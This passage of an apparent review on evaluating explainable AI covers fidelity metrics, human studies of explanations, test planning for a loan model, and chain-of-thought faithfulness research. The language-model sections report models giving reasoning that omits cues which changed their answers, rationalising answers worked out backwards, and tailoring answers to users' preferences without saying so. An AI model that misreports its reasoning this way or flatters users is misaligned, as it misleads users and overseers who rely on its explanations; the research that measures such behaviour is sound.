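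The researchers also computed seven metrics, such as the number of features that a counterfactual changes and its distance from real data, and tested whether they predict ratings. None of these metrics measures fidelity. All 85 counterfactuals were equally faithful in the basic sense that they changed the model's output, because the researchers had kept only those that did.

Across all the explanations, the trust score was the only metric that correlated significantly with the average rating. It compares a counterfactual's distance from real examples of its new class with its distance from other classes. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings.

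The correlations between metrics and people's ratings also differed between models. Several metrics, including the number of changed features, correlated negatively with ratings for the mushroom model, while most correlations were positive for the obesity model and none were significant for the heart disease model. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But 1 was the most favourable answer on their scale, so this conclusion holds only if they reversed the scores before computing the correlations. Either way, the same metric could be associated with better ratings for one model and worse ratings for another.

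Combining metrics did not predict ratings reliably either. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of statistical model, and on average each kind predicted ratings worse than guessing the mean. One of the better combinations used three metrics and accounted for 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. But it was the best of 127 combinations tried on 25 explanations, so the result was probably partly luck. With only 25 to 30 explanations per model, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so weaker ones may exist.

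Explanations with good ratings on one of the five scales tended to have good ratings on the others. A principal component analysis found a single underlying score that accounted for 74.1% of the variation in ratings, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.88. A team that reports understandability, plausibility and satisfaction separately may therefore be reporting people's general liking three times. Baer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own questionnaire, where the five statements correlated at .65 to .83 with one another but at most .24 with prediction accuracy.

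These figures do not prove that all five scales measured the same thing. If four scales agreed perfectly and the fifth was uncorrelated with them, a single component would still account for 80% of the variation and alpha would still be 0.88. A team that wants to treat two scales as separate could look for a change that affects only one. For example, replacing a familiar reason with a true but surprising one should make an explanation less plausible without making it harder to understand.

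*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* presents an automated score trained on human judgements to predict which explanations of image models people will prefer. Such a score could replace some preference surveys, but not tests of understanding.

### From understanding to decisions

The other link, from understanding to better decisions, matters whenever a team uses forward simulation in place of the users' real task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the same two kinds of explanation in both tasks. Participants saw photos of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. One explanation showed four meals the AI rated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

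In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people gave their own answer, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The AI was right on 75% of the meals.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
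| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences and trust both reversed between the two tasks. A team that chose the explanation people liked in the proxy task would have picked the one that was less popular in the real task. Popularity in the real task was no better a guide to performance, because most people preferred the list of ingredients but made more mistakes with it when the AI was wrong.

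People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both kinds of explanation, so the proxy task did not reveal the 15-point difference in how often people overcame the AI's errors in the real task. Overall accuracy there would not have revealed it either, because the AI was usually right. The figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients.

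Explanations as a whole seemed to help. Accuracy was 46% without AI, 68% with the AI's recommendation alone and 74% with an explanation as well. The difference between 68% and 74% was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the evidence that explanations added something is weaker than that p-value implies, because only 19 people saw recommendations alone and the analysis treated each person's 24 answers as independent observations.

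Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because they demanded different amounts of attention. People must study the explanation to predict the AI's output, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. Participants found the ingredient lists more demanding in the proxy task, and may have avoided that effort in the real task by agreeing with the AI.

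A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay closer attention, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. But the two experiments differed in more than attention. People in the proxy task were also told the true fat content, and the explanations in the real task included the AI's recommendation.

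These results show that two explanations can tie on a test of understandability and still differ in usefulness. They do not show that better understanding fails to improve decisions, since neither explanation led to better predictions of the AI. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give more direct evidence on that question, because people could predict the clearer model more easily but did not find it more useful.

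### Substitutes, necessary conditions or screening

The evidence is against using a good fidelity score as a substitute for a study with people. In the curve experiment, most participants stayed below 80% accuracy even with fully correct heatmaps. In the meal experiment, scores were equal on the proxy task but differed greatly on the real one. These experiments also do not provide the validation with people that Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for, at least for deletion, insertion or overlap with human boxes.

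A more modest view is that an explanation must pass an early test to succeed in a later one, but passing doesn't guarantee success. If so, a team can safely drop any explanation that fails. Baer and colleagues provide some support for this view, since nobody who saw the two least faithful kinds of heatmap predicted the AI well. They also cite three experiments, on bird species, architectural styles and logic puzzles, in which wrong explanations made people less accurate at the task itself. In the architecture experiment, people also did worse afterwards when they worked without the AI.

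Whether fidelity is necessary seems to depend on the task. Colin and colleagues tested a heatmap made without using the model, and people who studied it predicted the model about as badly as people with no explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues had people judge an AI's labels, the same kind of heatmap worked about as well as GradCAM. People can often recognize the object in a photo without help, but they can't guess a model's hidden rule. Fidelity is therefore most important when the explanation is people's only source of information about the model. In credit refusal notices, the law requires fidelity regardless of how people use the explanation.

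An explainer can also fail a fidelity metric without lacking fidelity. A team that dropped the explainers with the worst deletion scores in the study by Colin and colleagues could have lost some of the most helpful ones.

The evidence best supports using early tests as a quick screen to remove the worst explainers, accepting occasional mistakes. Such screening requires only a loose link between the layers. The curve experiment suggests that large losses of fidelity matter, so it makes sense to remove an explainer that clearly misrepresents a model whose workings are known. But there is little basis for using early tests to rank the explainers that remain.

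Suppose a bank has ten explainers left, two of which would help its loan officers, and a metric that is unrelated to helpfulness. If the bank tests only the top scorer with officers, it has a one in five chance of picking a helpful one. If it tests the top four, the chance that at least one is helpful rises to two in three. The same caution applies to forward simulation, which can remove explanations nobody can use but may miss an important difference between two that people understand equally well.

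Screening with people can also be cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explainer with 30 online participants at about $50 per task. A bank could use such a test to check whether an explanation is readable at all before taking up its officers' time.

An imperfect explanation can still be useful if its flaws don't affect what the user needs to know. The rule "approve everyone with proof of income" leaves out credit history. This omission doesn't matter to an applicant who wants to know how to get approved, but it would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether the model uses credit history.

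Imperfect explanations are also less risky when people can check the AI's answer. Some researchers think an explanation must let users verify a prediction to be useful, and *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies with heatmaps, mentions the criticism that heatmaps do not. Someone who sees four supposedly similar meals can compare them with the one on the plate and notice that the AI has mistaken churros for sweet potato fries. The participants who studied random curves could not check the answer this way during the test, and they did little better than guessing when the heatmap was well off target.

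## Testing language models that explain their own answers

Instead of using a loan formula, a bank could ask a language model to decide each application and explain its decision. An evaluator would then have no attribution scores to check, only text that could mention anything. Fluent text is easy to believe, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model partly used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method works and is what most people would expect to read, but the description left out the lookup table.

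Many researchers nevertheless rely on these accounts. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on models that write out their reasoning. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on that reasoning being a true account of the model's computation.

### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes a series of steps before giving its answer. "Reasoning models", which developers train to do this at length, usually write the steps separately from the final answer. A user can also ask any model for an explanation after it has answered.

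Whether a language model writes its explanation before or after its answer determines which tests are possible. The model generates text in sequence, and earlier text can influence later text. If the explanation comes first, an evaluator can edit it and see whether the answer changes. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, although the explanation may still be true. To test it, an evaluator has to change the original question or check what the explanation implies about other questions.

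The reasoning a model writes before its answer does not necessarily determine that answer. In another case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

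### Inserting a cue

In the most common fidelity test, the evaluator plants a known influence in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, for example A, then repeats the question with a cue that points to a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation should mention it.

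mention rate = switched answers whose text mentions the cue ÷ all answers that switched to the cued option

Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. The models' reasoning justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

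*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to newer models that write longer reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the same work's rate as below 20%, so these percentages are best read as approximate.

Newer measurements are often higher, but they depend heavily on what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall rate of 69.7% when a language model judged the texts and 82.6% when an automated process relied largely on keywords. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. A model might write that the professor suggested B, describe its own analysis and conclude that it "also" arrives at B. A keyword search counts this as a mention, but a judge that checks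 whether the text gives the cue as a reason for the answer does not. For cues that appeal to a person's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The higher rates in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that models have become more likely to disclose what influences them.

The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which cues had influenced the answers of 12 open-weight models. Keywords about the cue appeared in the reasoning in 87.9% of cases, but in the final answer in only 32.9%. A bank that tests a model's reasoning but sends applicants only the final answer would be testing text that the applicants never see.

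Models are more likely to mention a cue if they need several steps to use it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and subtracted the rate at which each gave the cued answer without a cue, since a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs. All eleven sometimes followed simple cues without mentioning them, some about ten times as often as others. They rarely did this when the cue required computation. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 percentage points above its rate without a cue.

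Professors' hints are artificial, so Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used cues that a working system might encounter. They asked 15 open-weight models about issues such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them information about the user's political or ethical preferences. When a model sided with the user, they checked its reasoning for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the preference.

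All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the preference came through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also stated it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. Between 43% and 58% of answers took the user's side, depending on how the preference arrived. Each question had only two sides, so some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance, in which case there was no influence to report.

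Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to say where each piece of relevant information came from and how it affected the answer. In seven models, this reduced the difference in unstated tailoring between preferences in the user's message and preferences returned by tools. In four others, it increased the difference. In four of the seven, the difference shrank mainly because unstated tailoring to the user's message became more common. A bank whose model looks up customer records should therefore plant cues in the records as well as in the loan officer's question, and should not assume that an instruction to cite sources will solve the problem.

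### What a missing mention shows

If a cue changes a model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the omission is a serious fault for anyone checking for improper influences. The stated reasons may still be true, because a cue can act through them. For example, a loan officer who hears that her manager dislikes an applicant might look harder for problems and refuse him because of the ones she finds. Her report could list her actual reasons without mentioning the manager.

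Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, looked for this kind of influence. They first repeated the cue test on three fairly small models and found that at least 80% of switched answers came without a mention of the cue. They then replaced the reasoning behind these answers with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had often contributed to the answer.

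Zaman and Srivastava also separated the cue's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the cued answer after that question and that reasoning:

direct effect = average of p(question with cue, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = average of p(original question, reasoning written with the cue) − p(original question, original reasoning)

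Suppose the cued answer has a probability of 0.10 without the cue. Adding the cue but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving the cue out but inserting the reasoning that the model wrote with the cue present raises it from 0.10 to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. Most of the cue's effect would then come through the reasoning, without the reasoning mentioning the cue. With the professor's hint, all three models showed a positive indirect effect on every set of questions.

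Zaman and Srivastava argue that many omissions are due to the limited length of an explanation, because repeated attempts often produce a mention eventually. One model given the professor's hint had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But a model that mentioned the cue 13% of the time would also reach 89% in 16 independent attempts, and a user normally reads just one. More attempts made little difference for the three models when the cue was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of marks beside the correct options. The model that judged the texts was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. The findings about reasoning replaced with dots still held when the researchers kept only texts without any of the cue's words.

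Other evidence suggests that a cue can also make the written reasoning less important. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured which reasoning steps affected a model's answers to 100 questions. Adding a cue sharply reduced the number of such steps, even on the 37 questions where the model had given the same answer without the cue. An unmentioned cue therefore seems to affect the answer sometimes through the written reasoning and sometimes without it, and the mention rate cannot distinguish the two.

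Even a high mention rate does not show that an explanation is complete, because the text may mention the planted cue but omit another influence. The test also requires models to follow cues, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that more capable models do so less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine.

### Shortening and editing the reasoning

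A different test checks whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran it on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 samples of reasoning, which averaged four sentences each. They cut each sample off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. Each time, they asked the model for its answer and compared it with the answer it had given after the full reasoning.

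They also had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. One problem asked what share of a population own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model clearly used the altered figure, since it calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct answer.

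The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake, averaged over all the places where they did so. A higher score means the answers depended more on the reasoning.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for shortening | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
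| logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| science facts (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing out the reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether extra room to compute was enough to improve accuracy, and it was not. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against the phrasing carrying hidden information. On most tasks, the answers of larger and more capable models depended less on the written reasoning.

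A low score is hard to interpret when the questions are easy. A model that can answer correctly without the reasoning will give the same answer however the reasoning is changed, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) notes earlier evidence that such scores largely follow accuracy. A model may also have several routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12. The model still answers 12, much as the loan formula still approves an applicant who loses one of two proofs of income.

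A high score can also mislead, because the model may change its answer only because the edited text is unlike anything it would write. *Thought Branches* (2025) avoids artificial edits by having the model continue its reasoning many times from different points and comparing the resulting answers.

Even when the answer depends on the reasoning, individual steps can be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe how a model can make an error and later continue as if it had not. For example, it might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 to find the perimeter. An evaluator can find such errors by reading the text closely, without access to the model's internals.

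### Changing a concept in the question

Evaluators can change the question to test explanations that a model writes after answering. They list the concepts in the question, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and remove or alter one at a time. For each concept, they measure how far the model's answers shift and compare this with how important the concept is according to the explanations.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) used this method on medical exam questions. In one question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on a Claude model's answers, at 0.32, compared with 0.10 for the next most influential concept. The model's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state. It was also among the most influential concepts for GPT-4o, whose explanations mentioned it only occasionally. Unlike a planted cue, the patient's mental state is a legitimate part of the case, so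 leaving it out could mislead a doctor who wanted to know what the diagnosis was based on.

Changing one concept at a time can make an accurate explanation seem wrong when two concepts are redundant, like the loan formula's two proofs of income. Artificial changes can also produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried this method on breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patient records.

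### Predicting answers to related questions

Simulation tests also work for language models. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an explanation lets people predict a model's answers to related questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. Chen and colleagues measured precision, how often a model's answers match what its explanations imply, and found that it was low and did not correlate with plausibility.

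The test is harder to apply when the model writes long texts instead of yes-or-no answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model explaining that a news summary should include the key event. From this explanation, a reader could predict that a summary of an article about the Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but not how it will be worded. The evaluator therefore has to score whether the summary contains the content the reader expected and ignore the phrasing.

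Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations add to prediction. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgements about real records, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the answers for similar records that differed in at most two features, both with and without the explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

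normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 percentage points still possible. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was highest for diabetes records (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (6.0%).

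About 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the gains were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger with the models' own explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but other models' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the gain could therefore come from sensible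 reasons that many models share, and a good score does not show that an explanation describes the computation behind a particular answer.

### Replacing participants with a model

All five predictors in that experiment were language models. Models are faster and cheaper to test than people, but they may learn much more from an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models with people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car was changed to one about a sports car. Participants predicted first without an explanation and then with one.

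The 28 participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. This small difference could be due to chance or to seeing each question twice. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing but irrelevant detail.

Language models doing the prediction task gained far more from explanations than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Reasoning written before the answer helped them about as much as explanations written afterwards. These gains may be inflated, because the models could decline to guess while people had to choose. On one type of question, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that refusals counted as errors.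 If so, explanations could have raised the score partly by making the model answer more often.

A model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. A team that used models in place of participants would have concluded that GPT-4's explanations made it much easier to predict, although the explanations barely improved people's predictions.

### Effects on people's decisions

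The same risk applies to tests of usefulness. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a text was written by a person or an AI. They were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone, and 51.2% to 55.2% of the time when they also saw an explanation from a language model, depending on which of five kinds it was. A language model given the same task and one kind of explanation scored 76.4%. The paper suggests that the model could already recognize AI-written text, so its score was poor evidence of how much the explanations would help people.

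The researchers also trained a model to write explanations that improve decisions, using either people's past decisions or decisions generated by a language model. Training on people's decisions worked better, mainly because the resulting explanations helped participants recognize AI-written texts. None of the other explanations had raised accuracy on those texts above 50%.

Explanations helped much more in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where a model's written arguments clearly improved accuracy. When people saw the model's estimated probabilities instead, accuracy was 47.0%, slightly lower than with the model's answers alone. People can check an argument against the LSAT question, but a reader told that a phrase is typical of AI has little to check that claim against.

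Links to sources could make other explanations easier to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research on AI-assisted search in which explanations and links helped people avoid relying too much on the AI, even though few inspected the evidence in the sources.

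## Planning the stages: order, pass marks and retesting

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues complain that existing frameworks group the qualities of an explanation without specifying when to measure each one. A team can fill this gap with a written plan. The team first names the user and the decision the explanation is meant to help with, then writes one claim for each layer. For each claim, it chooses a measure and a comparison condition, sets a pass mark before collecting data, and decides what to do if the system fails.

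The claim made for an explanation has to come first because it determines which measure is fair. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies of AI for breast X-rays and found that claims about explanations were often broader than the evidence for them. If a heatmap is supposed to mark a tumour, its overlap with the tumour is a sensible measure. Overlap would be the wrong test for a model in one of the studies that forecasts cancer years ahead, because its attributions for forecasts beyond about three years reflected general features of the breast.

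### A test plan for the loan model

Suppose the user is a loan officer who reviews the model's refusals and can overrule them. The bank wants officers to catch wrong refusals, such as one given to a self-employed woman who has a steady income but didn't send in her bank records. The explanation is a chart that starts from the highest possible score, 0.9, and shows the points an applicant lost, here 0.5 for missing proof of income and 0.3 for a blemished credit history. For the final test, the bank uses old refusals for which it later checked the applicant's income, so it knows which ones were wrong.

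| Layer | Claim | Measure | Comparison condition | Pass mark | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation algorithm | the chart matches the model | change in score when the bank supplies what is missing | the same chart with its two numbers swapped | exact match for all input combinations, and the swapped chart fails | repair the explainer before involving officers |
| Interface | officers can predict the model's decisions | correct predictions on new applications, half of them refusals | no explanation; placebic explanation | 80% correct, and 10 points above both comparison groups | redesign the chart, recheck its numbers and test other officers |
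| Whole system | officers catch more wrong refusals | shares of wrong and right refusals that officers overrule | the model's decision alone | at least 5 points more wrong refusals overruled, at most 2 points more right ones | find out whether officers used the chart, and consider dropping it |

The percentages are only examples. A real bank would set them according to how serious a missed wrong refusal is and how many extra mistakes it can accept. The bank can require an exact match in the first test because it knows the formula. For a more complicated model it would have to choose a tolerance, and research offers little guidance, since even the threshold that Baer and colleagues suggested for their curve heatmaps is uncertain. The swapped chart checks whether the test can detect a wrong explanation.

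A poor comparison condition can spoil an otherwise good test. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scan images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already seen every image once, which could explain part of both improvements. The bank should randomly choose which officers see the chart, and show each officer an application only once.

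### The arithmetic of several tests

Requiring a system to pass every test helps protect users from bad explanations, but it also excludes some good systems. If a good system has an 80% chance of passing each of three tests, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. For an 80% chance overall, it would need about a 93% chance of passing each test.

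A good system can fail by chance because every test uses a limited sample. Suppose officers now overrule 40% of wrong refusals and the chart would really raise this to 50%. The plan requires an observed gain of at least 5 points. The table shows roughly how often this chart would meet that requirement, assuming decisions are independent.

| Wrong refusals in each group | A chart that adds 10 points passes | A chart that adds nothing passes |
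|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 24% |
| 400 | 92% | 7% |

If the bank set the pass mark at 10 points, exactly the true gain, the good chart would fail about half the time however large the sample. With a lower mark, more good charts would pass, but so would more useless ones. Testing more applications at that lower mark would make good charts less likely to fail and useless ones less likely to pass.

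The tests are also probably not independent. A simple model is easier to explain accurately and easier to understand, so the same systems may tend to pass both tests. Using the same officers twice has a similar effect, because a group that happens to be good with charts will do well both times. But a change that helps one layer can harm another, as when the fake-news team hid low-scoring words to make its display clearer. If the chance of passing each of three tests is 80%, the chance of passing all three could be as high as 80%, if the same systems fail every test, or as low as 40%, if no system fails more than one.

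Repeated attempts make a useless chart more likely to pass. With 400 wrong refusals in each group, it has a 7% chance of passing the first time. If the bank redesigns it twice without improving it, the chance that at least one of the three versions passes is about one in five. The plan should limit the number of attempts, use new applications each time and report the failures along with the final result.

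Each layer needs its own pass mark, because a single average score, which some teams use, can hide a failure. An explanation that scores 20 out of 100 for fidelity and 95 for both understandability and usefulness has the same average, 70, as one that scores 70 on all three. A US bank could not use the first in a refusal notice, however clearly it was written.

### Testing the explanation as displayed

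A fidelity test has to cover the explanation that users see, because rounding can make a correct explanation false, just as filtering out small scores can. Suppose the loan officers' software rounds every score to the nearest 0.5. The 0.3 for credit history becomes 0.5, so it looks as important as proof of income, which stays at 0.5. A refused applicant's score of 0.4 and an approved applicant's score of 0.6 also both appear as 0.5.

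Rewording is riskier because a language model can add errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used language models to turn tables of SHAP values into short texts. One text about a student got a feature's value wrong, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the importance of two other features. To catch such errors, a language model extracted each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and a simple program compared these with the table. The writing model then corrected its text. With the best combination of model and method, three rounds of this reduced the number of texts with errors by 90%.

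This check assumes that the SHAP table is faithful to the model, so it can't replace the earlier fidelity test. It also covers only rank, direction and value, so a text could pass with an invented reason for why a factor matters.

Rewording can also lead to unequal treatment of groups. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The decision models had not used attributes such as sex, age or race. But when the language models had access to these attributes, they sometimes explained less to groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described them more negatively. Withholding the attributes mostly solved this problem. However, the language models still made plausible but false statements about certain feature values, and some groups had those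 values more often. A bank that sends out reworded explanations therefore needs to check the finished letters and compare error rates between groups.

### Which changes require new tests

A pass applies only to the system the team tested. When something changes, the team can keep some results but has to repeat other tests.

| What changes | Fidelity | Understandability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
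| the model | repeat | repeat if its decisions follow a different pattern | repeat if it makes different mistakes |
| the explainer or its settings | repeat | repeat if officers see different reasons | repeat if officers see different reasons |
| the interface | repeat on the new display | repeat | repeat unless the change is cosmetic |
| the user group | keep the result if the display is the same | repeat | repeat |
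| the kinds of applicant | repeat on new applications | repeat if new reasons appear | repeat |

Fidelity is worth retesting after a model update even if accuracy hasn't changed. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to recognize lung diseases in X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps from before and after a second phase of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows the overlap between the old and new heatmaps, where 1 means they marked exactly the same area.

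| Network | LayerCAM heatmaps | Grad-CAM++ heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The heatmaps moved even though the predictions stayed correct, and which network seemed most stable depended on the heatmap method. The networks may have started to use different parts of the image, so the experiment can't show whether the new heatmaps were less faithful, and that uncertainty is the reason to test again. Elangovan and Ting also want regulators to require new validation when a medical device manufacturer switches explanation methods.

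Changing the settings of the same method can matter just as much. Sarpong and Commey point out that SHAP software can draw an absent feature's value from the whole dataset, or only from cases that resemble the applicant in other respects. These generally give different results when features are related, as income documents usually are. The bank should record these settings with its test results, or a software update could change its explanations without anybody noticing.

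Moving a system to a new site can affect the model and its explanations differently. Pesapane and colleagues describe a breast X-ray model whose explanations still marked the relevant parts of lesions at other hospitals, even where its accuracy on some tasks had fallen. A hospital that adopted the model would have to check both its accuracy and its explanations.

### The FDA researchers' framework

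In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, propose a fixed order of tests: consistency (their name for stability), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. A team can run the first three on existing data. Only explanation methods that pass all three go on to medical experts, which saves the experts' time.

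The team then reports the results on a card. One part describes the method, its intended users and task, its known limitations and how the team validated it, and the other part gives the scores. The framework has no pass marks, so developers have to set and justify their own for each use.

Lago and colleagues tried out the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms (breast X-rays), half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They compared two methods of making heatmaps for a network that detects lesions. Eigen CAM picks out the main patterns in the network's internal activity, while Ablation CAM removes parts of the network to see how much each contributes to the output.

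| Criterion | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | changed the radiation dose and rotated the images | heatmaps varied noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | measured overlap with the lesion | Ablation CAM did much better |
| Fidelity | randomized the network's layers, and separately masked the brightest area of the heatmap | Ablation CAM did better; masking its brightest area lowered the network's accuracy, unlike with Eigen CAM |
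| Usefulness | no test | none |

The masking result is reasonable evidence that Ablation CAM found areas the network needed. One published example is less convincing, because masking the brightest area altered the heatmap a lot but left the prediction unchanged. Lago and colleagues interpret this as a sign of higher fidelity, but in a deletion test, an unchanged prediction usually suggests that the network did not need the masked area.

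The case shows how to measure three of the criteria, but not whether testing in sequence screens out weak methods. The tests had no pass marks, so neither method could fail, and both went through all three tests even though the heatmaps had varied in the first. No radiologist used the heatmaps, so nobody knows whether Ablation CAM would help radiologists find more lesions, or whether its better scores predict that it would. None of the 14 mammogram studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed had tested explanations with radiologists at work.

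### Plausibility and flawed models

Testing plausibility before fidelity can hide a faulty model. Lago and colleagues themselves mention a classifier that relies on patient information in the background of the image, much as the X-ray model relied on the scanner's letter. If a low plausibility score ends the evaluation, the team will discard the heatmap that could have exposed the fault. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls such a low score unfair to the explanation, since the fault is in the model.

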